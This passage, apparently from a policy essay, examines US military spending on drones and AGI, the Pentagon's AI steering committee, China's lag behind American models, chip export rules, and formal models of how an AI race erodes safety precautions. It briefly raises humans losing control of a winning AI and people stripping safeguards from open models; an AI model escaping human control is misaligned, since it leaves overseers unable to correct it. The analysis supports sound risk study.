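The largest budget request with "autonomous" in its title is for drones. At a Senate hearing on 19 May 2026, Senator Joni Ernst said the administration wanted to raise the budget of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group from $225 million in fiscal 2026 to $55 billion in fiscal 2027, more than 240 times as much. The Cipher Brief, which reported the exchange, says the group's job is to develop, test and field large numbers of uncrewed systems quickly.

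Congress has not simply agreed to the $55 billion request. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists an additional $3 billion in discretionary funds for the group, as part of $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them. The administration wanted part of its overall defence increase as one-time money, including $350 billion through reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* reports that the House committee left the $350 billion out of its bill. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee argues that progress on drones and other priorities requires steady annual increases rather than one-time infusions of cash. The $55 billion is therefore still a request,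 and it would be a mistake to quote it as military spending on AI.

Spending on drone fleets should not be counted as spending on AGI, because most of the cost is in airframes, engines, sensors and explosives. A drone's software needs to navigate and recognise a target, which takes far narrower skills than general intelligence. Drone and AGI spending could overlap if commanders used a frontier model to plan the movements of thousands of drones. That would raise hard questions about command, but the Pentagon would be buying the model from a company and connecting it to weapons, not building it.

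### What Congress has asked the Pentagon to do about AGI

Congress has told the Pentagon to prepare for AGI but has not told it to build AGI. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill to create an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee (U.S. Senate, 2025). By December negotiators from both chambers had added a similar body, called the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, to the annual defence policy bill (DefenseScoop, *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*, 2025). The defence bill became law on 18 December.

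The statute, available in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), required the defence secretary to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are to lead it. Its members must forecast which technologies could lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), assess whether adversaries are pursuing it, and write a policy for adopting and governing systems more advanced than any that exist. They must also consider how humans could override such systems. Their report is due by 31 January 2027, and the committee ends in December 2027. The statute defines artificial intelligence but not AGI, so the members will have to define it themselves.

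Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public evidence as of 30 June that the committee existed or had met. The Pentagon didn't have to announce either event, so it may still have met the deadline. Senator Jim Banks had written to the defence secretary in March to ask for a briefing. Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own, and it might meet only three or four times before its report is due. If the government were about to start a Manhattan Project for AI, it would probably have funded this planning committee.

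The same law contains nearly two dozen AI provisions. One requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses by June 2027 and to assess its major systems by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues point out that frontier developers will release many new models in the meantime. Systems with fewer than 500 users a year don't count as major, nor do those the Pentagon uses only for research and testing. A small experimental programme with a very powerful model could therefore fall outside the requirement, even though that kind of programme most needs checking. Another provision requires the Pentagon to set security standards for AI contractors and to weigh the benefits of those standards against the drawbacks of delay. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth favoured speed in a January 2026 memo, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect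 alignment".

The bills for fiscal 2027 mostly concern adopting AI. The House version, which passed on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The House committee's version also included a framework for deploying new AI models faster. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*, the Senate committee's bill would authorise a separate combatant command for autonomous systems and direct the Pentagon to deploy AI agents across the department. A July vote to begin debate in the full Senate failed. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, compares the two versions and lists a provision to keep government data out of the training of commercial models. If it became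 law, the Pentagon would pay for frontier models but withhold its data from their training, though that data is one of the few resources it has that the models' makers lack.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Pat Harrigan offered in June 2026, went further. It would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" inside the Pentagon, whose staff would define several tiers of AGI, run war games and plan responses to an AI emergency. They would also assess the value of a centralised, highly secure Pentagon project to develop AGI, and examine its chain of command, size, location and defences against Chinese espionage. Such a project would be very close to the one Aschenbrenner predicted, but Harrigan asked only for a study of it.

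### The Genesis Mission and the Super Intelligence Force

The Genesis Mission is easy to mistake for an AGI programme because the executive order that created it describes it as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Under the mission, the Energy Department's seventeen national laboratories share their data and supercomputers. Some of these laboratories design nuclear weapons, so the mission isn't wholly civilian. Pham, who wants the United States to have a national AGI project, complains that the Genesis Mission is not one. He sees no mechanism in it for involving private companies on the necessary scale, and he proposes a separate industry-led consortium to do this.

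The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026, is a task force of officials. Clayton chairs it, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Hegseth is a member, and Michael is one of three vice chairs. The other two run the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office, which makes them better suited to coordinating policy than to running a weapons laboratory. The group has 120 days to report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. It will also consider whether the law should require AI developers to tell the government about security breaches.

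The task force has modest powers. The Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that it will leave industry as the main manager of AI risks and recommend improvements under existing law. Its term could be extended, or an agency could take over its work. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that it lacked a durable strategy with congressional backing. But appointing an intelligence chief may matter more than the group's budget. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI* cites a Washington Post report that the intelligence agencies have sought a larger role in evaluating advanced models.

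### How the sums compare

Private spending is much larger than nearly all of these amounts. After first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). The table compares military sums with that figure. The military sums come from different years, and some are requests or ceilings, so the proportions are only rough.

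| Military money | Amount | What it pays for | Share of $725 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awards to four frontier developers, July 2025 | up to $0.8 billion | Use of commercial models and related work | 0.1% |
| Request for AI research, development and testing, fiscal 2024 | $1.8 billion | Research and military applications | 0.2% |
| Senate committee's addition for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, fiscal 2027 | $3 billion | Drones | 0.4% |
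| Administration's request for the same group, fiscal 2027 | $55 billion | Drones | 8% |
| Senate committee's total for military research, development and testing, fiscal 2027 | $203 billion | All kinds of equipment | 28% |

At that rate the four companies would spend the full $800 million in about ten hours. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because much of their spending is on data centres for ordinary cloud customers, but it also leaves out what OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers spend. Military money would still be a small fraction of the total under any reasonable adjustment.

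In 2000 Molloy told the Extropians that the public had no need to fund AI because the military was already doing it. Technology companies are now funding AGI, so the military has no need to. Researchers who refuse Pentagon grants will therefore do little to delay AGI, and defenders of those grants can't claim that the money keeps the United States ahead of China in frontier models.

The table also shows that the Pentagon could become a major funder if Congress wanted it to. The projection for OpenAI that Pham cites averages about $19 billion a year over six years, less than a tenth of the Senate committee's figure for military research and development. A project to match one developer might therefore be affordable even if its real costs were several times higher. Matching all four technology companies would take more than three times the military research budget. Aschenbrenner's project,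 with trillions of dollars for chips and power, would need a far larger political commitment than anything Congress has considered.

### Who directs the work, and who will do it

The companies can pay for AGI without the Pentagon, so the current dispute is over who directs them. The Pentagon wants suppliers to accept any lawful military use of their models. Anthropic refused, and their dispute began over contract terms, not funding. Officials can also influence developers by testing their models before release, controlling access to classified work or using emergency powers, which can matter a great deal even when the government spends little. The voluntary White House Accord of September 2026 likewise tries to shape how companies govern themselves without paying for their research.

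An official who wants to direct AI research also needs people willing to do it. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to analyse drone video with AI, and Google had a contract for part of the work, reportedly worth about $9 million at first. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

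The protest was a victory for Google's employees, but the Pentagon continued Maven through other contractors, including Palantir. A reader of *Snowdenizing UFAI* had expected agencies to get round researchers' pledges in much the same way. One company's staff can't stop the work by refusing to do it unless most of the capable researchers elsewhere also refuse, and Google's competitors had strong reasons to take the contracts.

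Company policies have since become much more open to military work. OpenAI removed its explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024. That November, Meta opened its Llama models to US defence agencies, and Anthropic announced a partnership with Palantir to supply its models to defence and intelligence users. Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025, arguing that democracies should lead in AI development. Its executives had adopted the West Point reasoning to argue for military work by private companies.

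Academic researchers have their own ways of justifying military funding. Widder and colleagues report that computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon distinguish weapons research from other military research. They classed Crusher, an autonomous tactical vehicle, as non-weapons research because the university had not attached any weapons to it. A company that sells a general-purpose model can make the same distinction even more easily, since the same model can draft a supply order and help choose a target.

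By May 2026, Michael was citing Google, Microsoft and Nvidia as proof that the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful use cases" was reasonable. Google employees can still protest particular military uses, as earlier employees did over Maven, but they can no longer point to a company rule against AI weapons.

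## Would a rival state build it first?

In China, as in the United States, companies rather than the armed forces build the most capable models. In 2026 most measurements put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones, and no other hostile state was close. It is much harder to tell whether the Chinese government is trying to reach AGI first.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

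Emil Michael told the Senate in May 2026 that American chips, power, innovation and investment gave the United States a "six to 12 month lead". The Cipher Brief reports that he also cited the latest evaluation from NIST, the US standards institute, as showing that the lead had grown by a few months. In an evaluation published on 1 May, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the American frontier. That fits Michael's range, but CAISI's key findings don't include any recent growth in the lead.

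CAISI gave the models nine sets of tasks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then treated the models like students sitting an exam. If a model has ability *θ*, a task has difficulty *δ*, and *P* is the model's chance of solving the task, then

log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *θ* − *δ*.

CAISI used the results to estimate the tasks' difficulty and the models' ability, on a scale where every 200 points of ability triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had roughly twelve times the odds of solving a given task. The eight months are counted from OpenAI's release of GPT-5, which performed about as well as DeepSeek's model.

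DeepSeek's own results made its model look only about two months behind. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. On one set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 44 and 78 percent. CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results, so it is less likely to have picked them to favor American companies.

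The same problem affects a much smaller estimate from October. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis of LiveBench scores, in which a newer DeepSeek model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4. A 3 percent gap in test scores doesn't show how long DeepSeek would take to catch up. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also warns that testers often run Chinese models through outside hosts that may degrade them, which would make the gap look larger than it is. CAISI, however, ran DeepSeek's model on its own servers.

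Other groups compare open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones. This gives a rough measure of the national gap, because the leading open models are mostly Chinese and the leading closed ones American. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* makes the comparison for cyber capabilities, using results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index and gives a separate cyber comparison in *Open-weight models*. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June.

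| Measured by | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with US models, all five fields | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with US models, overall | about 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with US models, cyber only | about 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | Best open models with best closed models, overall | 4 months on average |
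| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 with closed models, cyber only | 6 to 7 months |

UK AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in cyber capabilities through most of 2025, so the gap had probably narrowed by mid-2026. But a lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. If cyber capabilities double every five months, as Fist and colleagues reported, a model six months behind has less than half the leader's capability.

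New releases can also make the lead seem to vanish for a few weeks. When the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, it beat the leading American models in a test of front-end coding, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described the race as reset overnight. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 trailed the best American models in cyber capabilities. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In 41 tasks based on flaws in the Chrome browser's engine, K3 never gained full code execution, while the best American models did so in about 20. But K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, so it is still dangerous to poorly defended companies.

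By mid-September K3 had dropped from third to ninth in Artificial Analysis's model ranking, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that in late November the top American model scored 65 on that index and the top Chinese model 47, although a change in method accounts for some of the difference. These comparisons exclude unreleased models.

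Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so governments may disagree about who is ahead. The 2026 figures support them. In October an official could have cited a serious analyst for either a 3 percent gap or a lag of more than half a year.

### Chips and the November export rule

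American export controls limit the chips that Chinese developers can use. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, is the best China can buy with a licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, and that China was "probably many years behind".

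Michael had defended the sales to senators in May, saying the White House hoped to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and make them less eager to build a rival chip industry. The small number of orders suggests this isn't working. But China's own chips are still much weaker. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT performs 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, according to Tom's Hardware, while Nvidia's Rubin performs 35 to 50 quadrillion. China could compensate by using far more chips, if it could manufacture enough.

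Chinese companies also got round the controls by renting chips abroad. A 2023 rule stopped suppliers from sending advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it had no provision on renting them. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then filled with American chips, which Chinese firms paid to use remotely.

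On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department released a rule to close this gap. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. That threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026), far fewer than frontier training uses. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil will also need a licence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that data centres already over the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, and that the rule also covers training a model for a Chinese company.

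The rule depends on foreign data centres finding out who really owns their customers. It may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the Commerce Department used to advise that export rules did not cover cloud computing, and had asked Congress for a law to change that. China could also retaliate. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Beijing had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and threatened countermeasures days before the suspension was due to expire.

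Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai delayed its releases because it lost access to advanced chips, and suggests that China's lag could grow to nine months. Models released in mid-2026 used chips that their developers had bought or rented earlier, so the rule's full effect probably won't appear until 2027.

### Would China continue without the United States?

Premise 1 of the argument for a military project is that someone will build advanced AI soon, whatever the United States does. That timing is plausible but uncertain. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and note that many people now expect it within a decade.

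It is more doubtful that a rival would build advanced AI first whatever the United States does. On 8 September three American agencies, including the FBI and the NSA, accused Chinese developers of distilling US models, or training their own models on the outputs of stronger American ones, according to The Korea Times. Several Chinese laboratories deny relying on distillation. If the agencies are right, China's progress depends partly on American progress even when nobody steals model weights.

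Distillation can cheaply bring a follower close to the leader but not ahead, because it needs a better model to copy. Officials who stress distillation therefore weaken premise 2, that a hostile state could be first. But China also has research strength of its own. When CAISI tested another Moonshot model in November 2025, it noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at the country's frontier. These companies would probably carry on without American models to learn from, but more slowly.

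### Is Beijing trying to win a race?

Chinese developers have said they want AGI. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has called it his company's goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a step towards superintelligence. The government set out in 2017 to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also pushes companies and universities to share technology with the People's Liberation Army, under a policy called military-civil fusion. The army expects AI to transform warfare, and some of its 2025 tenders named DeepSeek's models.

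This is good evidence that the Chinese army wants to use AI, but much weaker evidence of a state project to build AGI. The Pentagon also buys commercial models and large numbers of drones without running an AGI project. A company's ambition also isn't the same as its government's, and executives have a reason to exaggerate theirs to impress investors.

Chinese policy has emphasised the adoption of AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published an "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through industry, science and public services, with a target of more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. A government that expected AGI to decide the future within a few years might have focused instead on building the most powerful model, but the two aims are compatible because sales of AI to factories and offices help pay for research.

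Helen Toner, who runs the Washington think tank Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Rob Wiblin in a September 2025 interview that she saw little sign that China's leaders shared Silicon Valley's belief in imminent AGI, although a few companies such as DeepSeek were betting on ever larger models. She also said that China had sent specialists in American affairs, who knew almost nothing about AI, to official talks in 2024. That suggests AI risk wasn't a priority for Beijing then, though it may just reflect how China handles the United States.

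*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* makes the fullest case that the supposed race is an American idea. The three risks in the title are that the United States could lose the race, that the race could start a war, and that humans could lose control of the winning AI. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would create the shortage of time that Shulman feared and also make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. They conclude that only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence, and that Washington could provoke China into joining one.

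They give several reasons to doubt that China is already racing. Beijing doesn't talk or act in public as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They add that a US government fully committed to racing would hardly have allowed H200 sales to China, though the November export rule has since weakened that point.

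Rendall and colleagues rely on Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI governance, for the origins of the race story. In "The most dangerous fiction" (2026), he examined the claim that China is racing to superintelligence to achieve lasting dominance, and concluded that this narrative "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. They compare it with earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat, as with the missile gap. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, wrote in August 2026 of the need to "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", and his company would benefit from both.

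The critique gives good reason to distrust what American companies say about China, but the companies could still be right despite their interest in the matter. China's public silence doesn't settle the question either, because an observer would expect silence both from a state that wasn't racing and from one that was racing secretly to surprise its rivals.

A secret Chinese project would need many chips, however. Beijing would have to take them from companies that are already short of them, and those companies' public models would then fall behind. But the American export rule would also hold those models back, so from now on a slowdown in Chinese releases will not be clear evidence of a secret project.

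Intentions can also change quickly. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Beijing published its national AI plan 16 months later, and many analysts think the match helped to prompt it. A dramatic American breakthrough could have a similar effect. Rendall and colleagues accept that China could start racing, so the dispute is largely over what would trigger it. They fear that Washington will, while supporters of a US project fear that China will race whatever Washington does. Chip factories take years to build, so for the next year or two China's capacity is a better guide to the danger than what its leaders say.

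### Would a Chinese AGI be a military one?

If a Chinese developer did reach AGI first, it would probably be a private company that needed customers far more than a military strategy. Z.ai, for example, which researchers from Tsinghua University founded in 2019, listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI. Mint reports that Bloomberg Intelligence expects China's AI industry to remain unprofitable until perhaps 2030 because so many companies are cutting prices to compete.

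China's army could still get hold of Chinese companies' work. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to help the intelligence services, and no independent court could stop the Communist Party from taking over a company. Party leaders would have to recognise a breakthrough and act before the company published it, but they could probably do so faster than an American president could seize OpenAI.

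Chinese companies' habit of releasing open models matters more than their legal status. If Moonshot published the weights of an AGI, as it has published those of Kimi, anyone could download it, including the Pentagon. No state would then have a decisive strategic advantage from owning the model, although states with more chips could run more copies. The danger would be misuse by anyone, including people who strip out the safeguards, which was Michael's worry about distilled models. A US project that finished first would do little to prevent this. Chinese companies may publish fewer weights as their models become more valuable, and Alibaba has already kept the larger version of its Qwen 4 model closed.

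### Russia and other states

Russia has no developer near the frontier, although Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world". It has far fewer advanced chips than the United States or China. The November rule applies to Russia, Iran and North Korea as well. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Very few of those projects could pay for a frontier training run today.

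Some of the autocracies better placed to build advanced AI are friendly to Washington. The United States has approved data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia with hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips, and Toner told Wiblin that the danger depends on who controls the chips. She noted that the Emirates score about 18 out of 100 on Freedom House's measure of democracy. If the local rulers controlled the chips, American exports would have helped create a contender that the usual argument about China leaves out.

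### How large a lead is enough?

A lead matters only if coming second is very damaging. Toner argued that competition with China might have no finish line, because AI could improve gradually and spread through many uses. A few months' lead would then be useful but would not justify a crash programme. If AI sped up its own development as much as Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, the same lead could be decisive.

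If the race has a finish line, the chance that China reaches it first depends on the estimated American lead and how wrong that estimate might be. The table assumes that errors follow a normal curve, so the true lead falls within one "typical error" of the estimate about two times in three.

| Expected US lead | Typical error 4 months | Typical error 8 months | Typical error 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
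| 6 months | 7% | 23% | 31% |
| 12 months | 0.1% | 7% | 16% |
| 24 months | almost 0 | 0.1% | 2% |

The published estimates for 2026 differ by about four months, and the lead could change a great deal before anyone builds AGI, so a typical error of eight months seems more reasonable than four. If the United States has an expected lead of six months, an eight-month error gives China nearly a one in four chance of being first, which is enough to take premise 2 seriously. The United States would need an expected lead of about 13 months to push that chance below 5 percent. A crash programme would then be unnecessary for most purposes, because even a perfect one could remove less than five percentage points of risk. Tighter export controls might achieve such a lead without a programme, though the theft of an American model's weights could suddenly eliminate it.

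A programme also takes time to organise. Suppose that merging the developers costs *d* months of work and that the new project then advances *m* times as fast as they did. If the United States is *B* months behind and the rival will finish in *T* months, the project catches up only if

*T* ≥ (*B* + *md*) / (*m* − 1).

If the merger disrupted work for six months and then made it 50 percent faster, the project would need 18 months to make up the lost time, assuming the United States and China started level. If China started a year ahead, the project would need three and a half years to catch up. These inputs are guesses, and the disruption would be smaller if the companies kept working while they merged. But if AGI were only a year away, such a merger would leave the United States three months behind where its companies would have been without it.

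## How much extra danger is winning the race worth?

A US military project could raise the chance of an American victory and also raise the chance of a disaster. Premise 6 therefore depends on how much danger a better chance of winning is worth. A short calculation can set a limit, using numbers that are only an illustration. Let *w* be the probability that the United States wins the race, and let *d* be the disaster risk, the probability that the winner's AI causes a catastrophe for everyone. Assume for now that *d* is the same whoever wins. A controlled American win is worth 1, a controlled rival win is worth *v*, and a disaster is worth 0. The expected value of the race is then

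(1 − *d*)(*w* + (1 − *w*)*v*).

If *w* is 0.7, *d* is 0.1 and *v* is 0.4, the expected value is 0.738. Suppose a military project would raise *w* to 0.85, which halves the rival's chance of winning. The expected value stays the same if the project also raises *d* to 0.189, so the better chance of winning is worth at most 8.9 percentage points of added disaster risk. Anyone who accepts these numbers should oppose a project that raises the risk to 20 percent, even though it makes an American victory much more likely.

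In general, a project that raises the chance of winning from *w* to *w*′ is worth added risk of at most

(1 − *d*)(*w*′ − *w*)(1 − *v*) / (*w*′ + (1 − *w*′)*v*).

The table gives this limit in percentage points, starting from a disaster risk of 10 percent. The last column uses a case from the previous section, in which the United States expects a 12-month lead but China still has a 7 percent chance of finishing first. That column assumes the project removes the 7 percent entirely.

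| Value of a controlled rival win (*v*) | Project raises *w* from 0.70 to 0.85 | Project raises *w* from 0.93 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 26.1 | 9.5 |
| 0 | 15.9 | 6.3 |
| 0.4 | 8.9 | 3.8 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The limit depends so heavily on *v* because the project helps only when it turns a rival's win into an American one, which gains 1 − *v*. A disaster destroys the value of either win. As *v* approaches 1, the gain approaches zero but the potential loss stays the same.

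Two people can agree about the Chinese government and still disagree about *v*, because *v* compares a Chinese victory with a disaster. If the disaster is human extinction, *v* could be close to 1, because extinction also prevents the lives of everyone who would have been born later, while a world under Beijing's domination might one day recover. Someone who expects the domination to be permanent and brutal, or who thinks the disaster would be terrible but survivable, would choose a much lower number. *v* is also high if winning brings no decisive strategic advantage, since Americans could then lose the race and still live much as before.

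A negative *v* means that a rival's win is worse than disaster. The project is then worth far more risk. But if *v* is −1 and the United States has only a 40 percent chance of winning, the expected value is negative and, strangely, raising the risk of disaster improves it. A government that thought this way and expected to lose would have a reason to make disaster more likely for everyone. A successful US project would put Beijing in that position if it considered an American victory worse than disaster.

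### How racing lowers safety

So far *d* has been a fixed number, but in a race each side's precautions depend on what the other side does. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives an early formal model of this problem, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ*, with every level equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

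A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* "enmity", meaning how much a team minds losing. 1 − *e* equals *v* above, so a *v* of 0.4 means an enmity of 0.6. They leave out enmity above 1, which corresponds to a negative *v*. When *µ* is large, differences in ability mostly decide the race and a team gains little by cutting corners, but as *µ* approaches zero, cutting corners alone decides the race and no team takes any precautions.

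The result also depends on what the teams know. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning rather than losing is worth *se*. But the team also adds *ε* of disaster risk in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. It stops cutting when *se*/*µ* equals 1/*n*, which gives

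*s* = *µ* / (*en*), and a disaster risk of 1 − *µ* / (*en*).

If *µ* is at least *en*, every team takes full precautions.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams gamble more. A team with capability *c* chooses a safety level of *c* / (*en* − *e* + 1), or full safety if its capability is high enough. As long as *µ* is below *en* − *e* + 1, the overall disaster risk is

1 − *nµ* / ((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)).

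If every team knows every capability, only the gap Δ between the top two matters. To overtake the leader, the runner-up has to cut its safety to just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety level. It would then win an AI that succeeds with about that probability. If it accepts defeat instead, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). The leader can afford precautions up to the point where the runner-up is indifferent between the two, which is

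*s* = Δ / *e*.

A lead larger than *e* therefore allows full safety. The disaster risk, averaged over all possible gaps, is

1 − *µ* / (*e*(*n* + 1)),

plus (*µ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹ / (*e*(*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ) if *µ* is larger than *e*.

The next table gives values for these formulas with *µ* set to 1, which means dropping every precaution helps a team as much as the largest possible difference in ability.

| Enmity | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
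|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (*v* = 0.8) | 2 | 0% | 44% | 19% |
| 0.2 (*v* = 0.8) | 3 | 0% | 46% | 26% |
| 0.6 (*v* = 0.4) | 2 | 17% | 58% | 48% |
| 0.6 (*v* = 0.4) | 3 | 44% | 66% | 59% |
| 1 (*v* = 0) | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 (*v* = 0) | 3 | 67% | 75% | 75% |

More enmity between teams always makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams nearly always does too. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, because then only weak teams cut precautions, and the best of many teams is rarely weak. Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities raises the risk. A team that learns it is weak knows it can win only by cutting precautions, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut its own to stay ahead.

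Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams, which seems to support Aschenbrenner's plan to combine the American developers. Suppose two American companies and one Chinese company compete with an enmity of 0.6, and everyone knows everyone's capability. Merging the American companies cuts the disaster risk from 59 to 48 percent. But that benefit could easily disappear if China feared the merged project more than it had feared the companies. If the Pentagon ran the project and this raised enmity to 1, the risk would be 67 percent, higher than before the merger.

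Military secrecy can raise or lower the risk in the model. With two teams and an enmity of 0.6, hiding capabilities from each other raises the risk from 48 to 58 percent. With an enmity of 1 and *µ* set to 2, it lowers the risk from 42 to 33 percent. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy makes it harder for rivals to build the trust they need to reach an agreement.

The model greatly simplifies the race by assuming that teams choose their precautions once, that nobody attacks anyone else, and that full precautions remove all danger. But if researchers don't know how to control a powerful AI, even a team with no rivals would face some risk.

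### Does a larger disaster deter anyone?

Newer models are meant to fill some of these gaps. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) model two rival states. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) model companies, although Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

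| Model | Players | What each player chooses | What makes the AI dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan | Two states | When to deploy AGI | Too little safety research before deployment |
| Roussel and colleagues | Two states | Whether to race or pause | A 15% disaster risk if the winner raced, none if it paused |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Two companies | How fast to advance | Capabilities that run ahead of safety knowledge |
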